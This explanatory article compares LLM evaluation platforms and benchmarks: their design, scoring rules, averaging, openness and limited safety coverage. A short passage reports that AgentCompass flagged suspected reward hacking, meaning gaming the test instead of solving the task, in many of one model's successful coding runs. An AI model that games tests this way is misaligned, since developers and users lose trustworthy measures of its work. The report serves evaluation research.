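# OpenCompass compared with HELM, the Open LLM Leaderboard, lm-evaluation-harness, FlagEval, C-Eval and CMMLU

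## What is each platform, and what does it measure?

OpenCompass is a platform for testing large AI models, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, runs it and offers free testing software, a catalogue of tests and public rankings. Six other projects partly overlap with it: HELM from Stanford University, the Open LLM Leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, lm-evaluation-harness from the research group EleutherAI, FlagEval from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and two Chinese exam-style test sets, C-Eval and CMMLU.

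A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most of the projects compared here started from or reacted against MMLU, a widely used English multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. An evaluation harness is software that gives a model benchmark questions and scores its answers. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their benchmark scores.

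C-Eval and CMMLU are benchmarks. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness is software for running benchmarks and has no ranking of its own. The Open LLM Leaderboard was a ranking that used this software. OpenCompass, HELM and FlagEval each combine software with rankings, and OpenCompass and FlagEval also build some of their own tests. The projects overlap more than they compete. For example, OpenCompass' dataset statistics page (*数据集统计*) lists both C-Eval and CMMLU as tests its software can run, so a CMMLU score may well have been produced with OpenCompass.

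### The Chinese test sets

The C-Eval and CMMLU papers appeared a month apart in 2023. Both argue that English benchmarks favour knowledge of the countries that produce them, and that translating the benchmarks does not remove this bias.

Huang, Bai and colleagues (2023), most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua University, posted the *C-Eval* benchmark on 15 May 2023. It has 13,948 four-option multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Of these, 1,409 are from middle school, 1,594 from high school, 6,249 from university and 4,696 from professional qualifying exams, such as those for physicians, tax accountants and tour guides. Eight of the hardest mathematics, physics and chemistry subjects form a subset called C-Eval Hard. Huang and colleagues drew mostly on mock exams and small local exams, many of them in PDF or Word files, to limit contamination. Contamination is the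 presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score.

*CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed on 15 June, from a team at MBZUAI (a university in Abu Dhabi), Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Microsoft Research Asia and other institutions. CMMLU has 67 subjects: 5 at primary level, 10 at middle or high school level, 23 at college level and 29 at professional level. The paper's text gives the total number of questions as 11,528, but a table gives 11,582, which matches the sum of its rows. The text also gives the number of China-specific subjects as 16, but the subject list marks only 15.

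More than ten of CMMLU's subjects seldom appear in standard exams, including Chinese food culture and Chinese driving rules. One China-specific question asks which of Confucius's disciples was good at business: Zigong, Zilu, Yan Hui or Zizhang. The answer is Zigong. A model can be strong at physics and still have been trained on little text about this.

The first results suggest that such questions measure something separate. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Baichuan2-13B, the best Chinese model in their test, in most subjects. Baichuan2 did better in eight, of which six were China-specific and the other two, arts and philosophy, contain a good deal of Chinese material. On C-Eval, the Chinese model GLM-130B trailed ChatGPT by 12.3 points in science and technical subjects but by only 1.1 in the humanities. All these models are long out of date, but their uneven results are still the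 best argument for testing in Chinese on Chinese material.

C-Eval and CMMLU are similar but separate test sets. Both are entirely multiple-choice and report only accuracy. Li and colleagues searched for identical questions and found 74 that appear in both.

### The harness and the leaderboard built on it

lm-evaluation-harness is the simplest kind of software for running tests on language models. The user picks a model and some tests, and the program returns scores. It covers whichever tests contributors have added. It is older than HELM, and "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models", the 2022 paper that introduced HELM, lists it among earlier efforts.

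Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, built its leaderboard on this harness in 2023. According to its article *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, one of the company's teams had tried to reproduce published scores and found it nearly impossible, because developers released scores without the code used to produce them and often chose the set-up that gave their model the best result. Every model on the leaderboard was given the same questions in the same order. By its second version, the leaderboard had evaluated more than 7,500 models.

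Version 1 included ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a scene), MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems in words). Models soon reached the human baseline on the first three, a case of saturation: the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. GSM8K and TruthfulQA had a different problem, since some developers had included them in training data. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the whole selection with six harder tests:

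- MMLU-Pro, a revised MMLU with ten options per question in place of four;
- GPQA, questions in biology, physics, chemistry and other fields, written by specialists with doctoral-level knowledge;
- MuSR, puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries;
- MATH, of which it kept only the hardest level of competition problems;
- IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as including a given keyword;
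- BBH, 23 difficult tasks from a larger collection called BIG-Bench.

The change kept the ranking informative for a while but also narrowed what it measured, as the comparison of safety tests below shows. Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025.

### HELM

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) makes HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang announced it on 17 November 2022 in Stanford HAI's *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them*. They objected that most existing tests reported one number, usually accuracy, and left everything else to separate tests that fewer people ran.

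HELM's unit is the scenario, a combination of a task, a kind of text and a language. The original design had 42: 16 core scenarios and 26 narrower ones that isolate a particular skill or risk. On the core scenarios the team measured seven things:

- accuracy;
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right;
- robustness, for instance to typing errors;
- fairness, for instance when the dialect changes;
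- bias;
- toxicity;
- efficiency.

HELM tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Earlier work had tested these models on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised that to 96%. The tests took more than 4,900 evaluations, $38,000 in fees for commercial models and almost 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

HELM's extra measurements were partly worthwhile. Bommasani and Liang found that accuracy generally rose together with robustness and fairness, so accuracy alone was often a good guide to the other two. But in some scenarios, certain models lost a great deal of robustness or fairness, which an accuracy ranking would have hidden. Bommasani and Liang also acknowledged that the first version of HELM lacked languages other than English, newer uses such as copywriting, and any measure of how people and models work together.

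HELM has since grown from one large test into a framework with many leaderboards. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists extensions for image understanding, image generation, audio, tables and medicine, as well as leaderboards for finance, multiple languages, world knowledge and regulatory compliance. The project has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026.

### OpenCompass

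OpenCompass dates from 2023. *OpenCompass* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software works. The order of its steps is useful to know because the other harnesses do much the same job.

To start a run, the user names the models, benchmarks and scoring method in a Python file or on the command line. The program pairs every model with every benchmark, so two models and three benchmarks give six jobs. A component called the partitioner splits these into smaller independent tasks, for example by dataset size or the number of workers available. The runner then sends the tasks to a single computer or a cluster, tracks them and restarts any that fail.

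In the inference stage, each task loads a model or connects to one over the internet, turns the benchmark questions into prompts (with worked examples if the user wants them) and saves the model's answers. Scoring follows as a separate round of tasks, which the partitioner and runner handle in the same way. The software first cleans up the formatting of the answers. It then marks them by fixed rules, such as finding the letter of the chosen option, or sends them to an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. A third method, the cascade, applies the rules first and sends only the answers that fail them to the judge, which saves money. Finally, the summarizer collects the scores in a table and can merge the parts of a composite benchmark into one figure.

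In May 2026, Cao and colleagues described OpenCompass as a text-only system and listed image tests and multi-turn conversations as future work. According to its release notes, OpenCompass added multi-turn testing on 27 July 2026 and image tests on 25 August, when it integrated VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for models that handle both images and text. Users can now run text and image benchmarks in one workflow. The notes list over 100 datasets covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, science, language, long texts and safety, while the online catalogue has about 230 entries.

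Its rankings use far fewer benchmarks. CompassRank, OpenCompass's leaderboard website, has an academic leaderboard. The version that Cao and colleagues print uses six public benchmarks: IFEval, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions across many disciplines), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The first three were also in version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and CRFM names the same three among HELM's standard tests. On their main public benchmarks, then, the Chinese and Western platforms have measured much the same abilities. OpenCompass differs more in its official ranking, which uses CompassBench, a test set that it builds itself and keeps largely closed.

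The newest addition is the evaluation of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. On 30 September 2026 the laboratory released AgentCompass, which by then supported more than 30 benchmarks. *AgentCompass* (AgentCompass Team, 2026), a paper from July, when there were just over 20, grouped them into tool use, web research, scientific reasoning, coding and productivity. The design separates the benchmark, the environment in which the agent acts, and the "harness". "Harness" has a narrower meaning here: a program, such as Claude Code or OpenHands, that turns a bare model into an agent by managing its prompts and tools.

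Separating the model from the agent program shows how much of an agent's score comes from the model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repair tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 44% with the agent program Mini-SWE-agent and 63% with OpenHands, while GLM-5.2 scored about 82% with both. A table that gives one agent score per model without naming the agent program omits a factor that can affect the score more than the choice of model.

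AgentCompass also records each step an agent takes, so researchers can see how it reached an answer. The AgentCompass Team searched successful coding runs for suspected reward hacking, which is behaviour that looks like gaming the test instead of solving the problem. The team flagged 39.12% of these runs for GLM-5.2 and 0.82% for DeepSeek-V4-pro. These are upper-end figures because the team counted any action that looked like hacking, even without evidence that it produced the correct result. GLM-5.2 also had the highest scores in the team's table on both coding benchmarks, and a leaderboard that listed only scores would not show the suspected hacking.

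### FlagEval

FlagEval is the closest Chinese counterpart to OpenCompass. BAAI's *FlagEval evaluation platform* (2025) gives a launch date of 2023 and describes a system that covers more than 800 open and closed models, over 40 "capability dimensions" (such as reasoning and mathematical skill), five major tasks and four categories of metrics. Its core toolkit integrates more than 20 benchmarks for text, images and audio. This catalogue is much smaller than OpenCompass's, although the counts are not exactly comparable because either project may count a family of tests as one entry or as several. BAAI also produces its own data, including recordings of Mandarin speech by small children and by people over 75, and CMMU, a set of 3,603 exam-style questions that combine Chinese text with images.

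FlagEvalMM (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models that work with images and video. It has an evaluation server, which holds the questions and scores the answers, and a model runner, which fetches the questions and sends back the model's answers. The two can run on different machines, so the software a model needs cannot conflict with the scoring software. FlagEvalMM tests how well models understand images and how well they generate images and video. VLMEvalKit focuses on image-and-text understanding and does not test generation.

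Because generated pictures have no answer key, BAAI had three people rate them for its leaderboard on consistency with the prompt, realism, aesthetic quality and safety. It also ran automatic measures. The automatic scores for consistency correlated with the human ratings at 0.76 (1 would be perfect agreement), and those for aesthetics at only 0.59. He and colleagues concluded that people still have to do part of the evaluation.

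Instead of using an answer key, FlagEval-Arena has people compare two models' outputs side by side, as the American site LM Arena does. It covers language models, models that read images, and models that generate images or video. Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025, *FlagEval-Arena*) built it for a Chinese audience, including general users as well as technical ones, and included more models from Chinese institutes. They report that their results differ from LM Arena's in interesting ways. The different audience makes this plausible, though a different choice of models and prompts could have the same effect.

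### How much of this concerns safety?

Rather little. All seven projects are mainly about capability, and the share of safety testing varies from modest to none.

Of these platforms, HELM covered safety most extensively in its original design. Bias and toxicity were two of its seven measures, and its targeted scenarios covered disinformation and the reproduction of memorised or copyrighted text. In the disinformation tests, two of the models wrote realistic headlines supporting a given claim, but results were more mixed when the prompt asked for text urging people to act. HELM's later leaderboard on regulatory compliance continues this work.

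Ten of the roughly 230 entries in OpenCompass's catalogue (about 4%) are labelled "Safety". They include tests for toxic text and social stereotypes, as well as Adversarial GLUE and PromptBench, which actually measure how well a model handles altered wording. A few related tests, such as FLAMES, are listed under "Alignment" instead. Users can therefore run safety tests with the software, but none of the six benchmarks on the academic leaderboard is a safety test. AgentCompass has no safety category either, although its search for reward hacking is close to a safety test.

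TruthfulQA, which OpenCompass classifies under safety, was the closest to a safety test among the named benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard. Version 2 of the leaderboard dropped it without a similar replacement. With lm-evaluation-harness, how much of the evaluation covers safety depends on what the user chooses to run.

C-Eval and CMMLU do not test safety. Huang and colleagues' C-Eval paper expressly leaves safety, bias and robustness to future work. Both sets contain questions on law and morals, but a model's ability to give the expected answer is weak evidence of how it will behave.

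BAAI has put much of its safety work on a separate platform, FlagSafe, so a reader who looked only at FlagEval's rankings would underestimate how much BAAI does on safety. FlagEvalMM does include the human safety rating for images, but that rating barely separates the models. Nine image generators scored between 92.86 and 100 out of 100, while their aesthetic scores ran from 57 to 79. BAAI released FlagSafe in May 2026 with Peking University and other Chinese institutions. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) describes three strands: red-team exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses; blue-team work on defences; and "white box" research into a model's internal workings.

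| Project | Type | Maker | Languages | Kinds of task | Measured beyond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass | Harness, test catalogue and leaderboards | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese and English, some multilingual tests | Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, science, code, long texts; images through VLMEvalKit; agents through AgentCompass | Quality of open-ended answers; some safety tests; suspected reward hacking by agents |
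| HELM | Harness and leaderboards | Stanford CRFM | English at first, others later | Question answering, summarising and other text tasks; later images, audio, tables, medicine and finance | Calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, efficiency |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Leaderboard | Hugging Face | English | Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, following instructions | Truthfulness, in version 1 only |
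| lm-evaluation-harness | Harness | EleutherAI | Depends on the tests chosen | Depends on the tests chosen | Depends on the tests chosen |
| FlagEval | Harness, own datasets and leaderboards | BAAI | Chinese and English | Text, images, video and audio | Human ratings of generated images, including safety; side-by-side comparisons |
| C-Eval | Benchmark | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and others | Chinese | Multiple-choice exam questions in 52 subjects | Nothing |
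| CMMLU | Benchmark | MBZUAI, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and others | Chinese | Multiple-choice questions in 67 subjects, including everyday Chinese life | Nothing |

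## Why does the same model get different scores on different platforms?

Platforms that use the same benchmark can still differ in how they word the prompt, read the model's answers and combine the results. Each of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### One question, several ways to mark it

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* uses an MMLU question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The right answer is A (through transporter proteins called GLUT4), and the other options are B (only when insulin is present), C (via hexokinase) and D (via another kind of transporter).

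A language model reads this as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Likelihood scoring takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and marks it. Generative scoring lets the model write a response, then extracts the answer and marks it. In the formulas below, x is the prompt (the question, the options and the word "Answer:") and P(t | x) is the probability that token t comes next.

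The original MMLU code, from the Berkeley team that made the benchmark, compares only the four letters:

chosen option = the k in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(k | x)

Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model gives a probability of 0.20 to A, 0.15 to B, 0.05 each to C and D, and 0.40 to "The", because it is about to write a full sentence. A platform that compares only the four letters marks the model correct, because A has the highest probability among them.

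Early HELM looked at the model's whole vocabulary V:

correct only if the t in V with the highest P(t | x) is the right letter

"The" now ranks above A, so the same model gets no credit. To make this less likely, HELM, the original code and the harness all put five solved examples before each MMLU question to show that a single letter should follow.

In early 2023 lm-evaluation-harness compared whole answers, meaning the letter followed by the text. For an answer k made up of tokens a₁ to aₙ, the score was

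S(k) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

and the answer with the highest S(k) won. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so long answers tend to lose. Say that answer A has ten tokens and a total of −9, while answer C has five tokens and a total of −6, with B and D further behind. C wins and the model loses the point. Dividing S(k) by the number of tokens gives −0.9 for A and −1.2 for C, and A wins again. But models split text into tokens differently, so the harness also reports a version that divides by the length of the answer in bytes.

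OpenCompass has a related rule for base models, which have only learned to continue text. According to OpenCompass' *FAQ*, the software joins each option to the question and picks the sequence with the lowest perplexity. For a sequence of N tokens t₁ to t_N, the standard formula is

perplexity = exp(−(log P(t₁) + … + log P(t_N | t₁, …, t_N₋₁)) / N)

If the four sequences differ only in a final one-token letter, this rule and the original MMLU rule choose the same option. If the sequences contain the full answer texts, the length and wording of the answers again affect the choice. OpenCompass can also compare the letters directly but rarely does, because a stray space next to a letter can change how the text splits into tokens and make the result unreliable.

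OpenCompass uses generative scoring for all tests of chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions, partly because probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. A chat model might write two sentences about GLUT4 and end with "so the answer is A", and a text-matching rule then picks out the A. If the model describes GLUT4 correctly but never gives a letter, the rule may find nothing. Under the 2024 rules for CompassBench, OpenCompass specified an answer format and marked a response wrong if it broke the format and no answer could be extracted. A base model and its chat version may therefore get different OpenCompass scores partly because they are marked differently.

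### The 2023 MMLU investigation

In 2023 users noticed that LLaMA, then the top model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, had a much lower MMLU score there than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face ran eight models through three programs to find out why. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
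| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

(The article's text gives 0.637 for LLaMA 65B with the original code.) Falcon-40B scored higher than both LLaMA models with the harness and lower than both with the other two programs. Scores were also closer together with the harness, because strong models lost points and GPT-NeoX-20B, which had been barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing, gained seven points.

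The prompts also differed slightly. For example, the harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices", so the experiment did not isolate the scoring rule. But HELM and the original code also had slightly different prompts, and their scores differed by at most 0.024 for each of the eight models. The harness's comparison of whole answers is therefore the more likely cause of the large gaps.

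Contributors to the harness then rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began re-running the whole leaderboard. An MMLU score from early 2023 means little without a stated software version.

HELM moved further towards generative scoring. Its original design could score multiple-choice questions either by using token probabilities or by having the model write the letter of its answer. In May 2024, Mai and Liang chose the second method in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* because newer commercial models such as Claude 3 did not provide probabilities. They also tested all 57 subjects. Two earlier HELM leaderboards had used only five, so one model can have two different MMLU scores within HELM.

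Mai and Liang compared their HELM results with the developers' figures for 25 models. All eight closed models scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower on HELM, while 16 of the 17 open models scored within two points of those figures. Some developers had used favourable methods. Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with a special prompting technique and 83.7% with the usual five examples, but compared the higher figure with a GPT-4 score from the usual method. HELM's plain prompts may also have put some closed models at a disadvantage. Claude 3 kept replying in full sentences until the team added an instruction to give only a letter.

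### OpenCompass against the harness

The most direct comparison of OpenCompass with the harness is by Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*. They tested four base models (Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2) on HellaSwag, MMLU, MedQA, which consists of questions from medical board exams, and OpenBookQA, a test of common-sense reasoning. They standardised the prompts and gave no solved examples. Each model got four scores per benchmark: one from OpenCompass's comparison of letters and three from whole-answer likelihoods, either raw, divided by tokens or divided by bytes. These are the results for Llama2-70B, in per cent:

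| Scoring rule | HellaSwag | MedQA | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass, letters | 82.3 | 25.1 | 66.5 | 61.2 |
| Harness, raw | 64.8 | 50.8 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Whole answer, divided by tokens | 82.8 | 47.1 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
| Harness, divided by bytes | 83.8 | 47.0 | 61.4 | 60.6 |

The paper reports differences of "between 5% and 26%", meaning percentage points. The largest, between 25.1 and 50.8 on MedQA, is not typical of the two platforms. On MMLU, the OpenCompass and raw harness scores differed by 0.7 to 4.4 points across the four models. On MedQA, all four models scored between 22.9% and 25.1% under the OpenCompass rule, little better than guessing. Since the same models could answer with letters on MMLU, this looks more like a problem with MedQA's format or set-up than a general difference between the platforms.

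Some other large gaps arise between scoring rules within the same harness. Llama2-70B gained 19 points on HellaSwag when the harness adjusted for answer length, because the raw rule favoured short answers. The same correction lowered its MedQA score by almost four points, and no single length correction works best on every benchmark.

In Pimentel and colleagues' study, as in Hugging Face's investigation, changing the scoring rule changed which model came first. On OpenBookQA, Mistral-7B led Llama2-70B by 64.6 to 61.2 under the OpenCompass rule but trailed it by 54.0 to 65.4 under the raw harness rule. Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless write that Llama2-70B beat the other models on every benchmark whichever rule they used. The study does not cover generative scoring, which OpenCompass uses for chat models, so it is weak evidence about today's OpenCompass rankings.

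### Newer comparisons

Later work shows that generative scoring also has large effects on results. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared it with likelihood scoring on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test. Gemma-4 led Qwen3.6 by 86.6% to 59.2% under likelihood scoring, but Qwen3.6 led by 85.9% to 45.7% when the models wrote their answers.

A third option is to hide the choices, let the model answer freely and have another model check its answer against the correct one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that this also changes the rankings. Commercial chat models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, and some open models that did well on multiple choice dropped markedly. The method cost no more than ordinary multiple choice, partly because models wrote longer answers when they could see the options.

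Two platforms that both use generative scoring can still disagree, because each has to choose a limit on answer length and a rule for extracting the result. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. The model scored 51.55% with a limit of 256 tokens per answer, which cut off 59.2% of the answers, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. In a separate test, Verma applied three extraction rules to the same saved answers. Taking the last number in the text gave a score of 90.37%, taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%, and the third rule gave 54.59%.

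The program that runs the model also affects its score. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Agent tests add another layer of software, the agent program. The first section described how much the choice of agent program can affect results, and *AgentCompass* warns that different versions of one program, or adaptations to a particular benchmark, may also change them.

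*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) rebuilt 14 HELM benchmarks and compared its model rankings with HELM's. The average rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four, which the study excluded because their rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format. The split between the two groups is informative, but the exact figures are not, because only three models appeared in both sets of results and a single swap of neighbours among three models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

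Readers can rarely check which set-up produced a score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 5,079 MMLU-Pro results from eight organisations and found that 98% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them.

### LLM judges and the cascade evaluator

An LLM judge can accept correct answers that a text-matching rule marks wrong. In the example in OpenCompass' *LLM as Judge Evaluation*, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and replies "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The user chooses the judge, so two people can run the same benchmark in OpenCompass with different judges and get different scores.

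The cascade evaluator, which OpenCompass added in April 2025, has two modes. In cascade mode, the judge marks only the answers that the rule rejected. In the documentation's example, the rule accepts 70 of 100 answers, the judge accepts 15 of the remaining 30, and the final score is 85%. In parallel mode, the rule and the judge both mark every answer, and an answer counts as correct if either accepts it.

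OpenCompass describes parallel mode as potentially more lenient. It is more lenient than using the rule or the judge alone, but it should give the same verdicts as cascade mode, because both modes accept any answer the rule accepts and leave the rest to the judge. Their verdicts can differ only if the judge rates the same answer differently on two occasions, which can happen because language models do not always give the same output twice.

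Parallel mode costs more but also shows which answers the rule accepted and the judge rejected. Neither mode uses this information to lower the score. The judge can only add points, so the cascade evaluator corrects for rules that are too strict but not for rules that are too loose.

Scores can vary widely between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks marked by a judge, 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Both the agent and the judge varied between runs, and the judging system wrote new marking criteria each time. An OpenCompass judge with a fixed reference answer should vary less.

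Open-ended writing has no correct answer, so the judge in the 2024 version of CompassBench rated each response against a reference response on a five-step scale, from much better to much worse. The score therefore depends on both the reference response and the judge.

### How averaging changes the order

Platforms that agreed on every individual score could still rank the models differently. OpenCompass's academic leaderboard takes the plain average of six benchmarks. In the version printed in the 2026 paper *OpenCompass*, GLM-5 is ahead of GPT-5 by 78.98 to 78.84:

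| Benchmark | GLM-5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 93.16 | 94.64 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.13 | 28.51 |
| GPQA | 85.35 | 86.36 |
| AIME 2025 | 95.83 | 94.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.23 | 86.21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 86.19 | 83.24 |

GPT-5 is better on four of the six benchmarks. Without AIME 2025, it moves ahead overall, averaging 75.79 to GLM-5's 75.61. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points there. GLM-5 would lose its overall lead if it solved, on average, about a quarter of a question fewer. A lead this small is no reason to prefer one model to the other.

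HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate. With M models and S scenarios, the formula for a model m is

mean win rate = (1/S) × the sum, over all scenarios, of (number of models that m beats) / (M − 1)

This avoids adding up measures with different scales, but it ignores the size of each win, and a model's result depends on which other models are in the table. Applied to the top five models in the OpenCompass table, it gives a very different order:

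| Model | Average score | Mean win rate among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 81.32 | 67% |
| GLM-5 | 78.98 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 78.84 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.22 | 42% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.22 | 46% |

GLM-5 falls from second place to last. It scored lowest of the five models on three benchmarks, but mostly by small margins, and the plain average reflects the full size of its larger lead in coding. HELM's newer general leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, ranks models by mean score instead.

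Version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard also averaged six benchmarks, but first corrected the multiple-choice ones for guessing:

corrected score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

Version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard rescaled scores so that the level expected from guessing, and anything below it, became zero. MMLU-Pro has ten options, so guessing gives 10%, and Llama-2-7B's raw 18.61% became 100 × 8.61 / 90 = 9.57. In the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user got the raw figure because their code set the guessing level for MMLU-Pro at zero, and could not explain the published one. Another user in the thread worked out that a published IFEval score of 25.19 was probably the average of two measures, 18.48% for prompts in which the model obeyed every instruction and 31.89% for individual instructions.

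For scores above the guessing level, this correction cannot change the order of models on a single test, but it can change the overall ranking because it widens gaps more on some tests than on others. A one-point gap in raw scores becomes 1.11 points on MMLU-Pro, 1.33 on the four-option GPQA and 2 on MuSR's two-option murder mysteries, but stays at 1 on MATH. If model A leads model B by 3 points on MATH and trails it by 2.5 on GPQA, A is ahead overall on raw scores, but B is ahead after the correction.

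CompassBench sets its weights openly. According to 司南's *Gemini-3-Pro-Preview登顶,大模型迈入Agent元年* (2026), an announcement under OpenCompass's Chinese name, the January 2026 ranking of 26 models used this formula:

total = (language + reasoning + knowledge + code) / 8 + (mathematics + tool use) / 4

A point in mathematics or tool use therefore counts twice as much as a point in any of the other four areas. Suppose one model is 4 points better than another in both mathematics and tool use and 3 points worse in each of the other areas. It wins by 0.5 points under these weights and would lose by 0.67 if all six areas counted equally.

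For that ranking, 司南 ran every dataset four times and averaged the results, which reduces chance variation. It also bought access to commercial models through public services and warned that unstable connections or sensitive-word filters could leave some questions unanswered. A model's score can therefore depend partly on the service that supplied it.

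## Who runs the rankings, and what can an outsider check?

Whoever runs a ranking chooses its tests, prompts, scoring rules and weights, and each choice can change the order of the models. To judge the result, an outsider needs to know who made those choices, who paid for the work and how much of it others can inspect.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs OpenCompass, and BAAI, which runs FlagEval, are state-backed Chinese institutes. Stanford CRFM is a university centre, Hugging Face is a private company, and EleutherAI is a non-profit. C-Eval and CMMLU come mainly from academic groups.

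A leaderboard needs more continuing funding than a benchmark, because each new model has to be tested and somebody has to pay for the computing or for access to commercial models. CMMLU's makers had little left to pay for once it was online, since users run it on their own machines. The 2026 paper *OpenCompass* lists 30 authors but does not name a funder or show how much the laboratory spends on its rankings.

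### Four kinds of openness

A project can open its code, its test questions, models' answers, and admission to its ranking. OpenCompass, HELM, FlagEval and lm-evaluation-harness all have open code, but the rankings differ a great deal in how open the other three are.

| Ranking or test | Questions | Models' answers | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass, academic ranking | Public | Outsiders can generate them again with published scripts | OpenCompass adds recent models at irregular intervals |
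| OpenCompass, official ranking | Samples only | A few examples | Developers apply by email |
| HELM | Mostly public | Public | Stanford's team and its partners chose the models |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Public | Public archive of detailed results | Anyone could submit an open model until March 2025 |
| C-Eval | Public, but the makers withheld the answers to the main test | Users generated and uploaded them | Anyone could upload a model's answers |

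HELM lets outsiders check the most. Stanford CRFM provides a web page for inspecting individual prompts and responses. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, a reader may also find the extracted answer, the score for each question and a record of errors. With these details, the reader can tell whether a model lost a point because it was wrong, refused to answer, used an unexpected format or never received the question.

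Outsiders cannot repeat every HELM result. Licences or privacy rules keep some medical and business datasets private, and a company may change a commercial model without renaming it.

The Open LLM Leaderboard was the most open to submissions. Any user could submit an openly available model, and Hugging Face ran the tests. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page gives a total of more than 11,000 models since 2023. The public *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still holds 7,059 datasets from the first version.

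C-Eval's makers released all its questions in 2023 but withheld the answers to 12,342 of them. To get a score on these, a user ran a model on the questions and uploaded its choices to the C-Eval website. This prevented developers from copying the official answers into training data, though they could still write their own answers to the public questions. It also prevented outsiders from checking the official answers for mistakes. CMMLU's makers released both the questions and the answers.

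BAAI publishes FlagEval's testing code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. However, BAAI bars commercial use of its recordings of children's and older people's speech. It also has an Open Chinese LLM Leaderboard, which uses only Chinese test data. The directory page *Open Agent Leaderboard* describes the Chinese leaderboard as running on FlagEval, which supplies the computing power.

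### OpenCompass's two text rankings

The academic ranking uses public benchmarks. OpenCompass' *CompassAcademic Leaderboard* points readers to the prompts and to scripts for reproducing the scores, and the OpenCompass documentation includes a guide. Anyone with enough computing power can download one of the ranked open models, run the scripts and compare the results with the published scores.

The tests in the academic ranking have changed over time. One version had eight benchmarks, including BBH, MATH-500 and the programming test HumanEval. The version in the 2026 paper drops those three and adds Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of six. Averages from the two versions are not comparable.

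Since July 2024, OpenCompass's policy has been to publish the scoring rules and sample questions for its official ranking, which is based on CompassBench. OpenCompass's *CompassBench 介绍* prints the full instructions for the LLM judge, which receives a checklist for each question and is told to declare ties only sparingly. For mathematics and agent tasks, the real test uses different questions of a similar type to the samples. An outsider can therefore study how CompassBench marks an answer but cannot repeat the test.

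Besides the weights, the four averaged runs and the purchase of access to commercial models, 司南 set out these rules for OpenCompass's official ranking in January 2026:

- It updates the ranking every three months.
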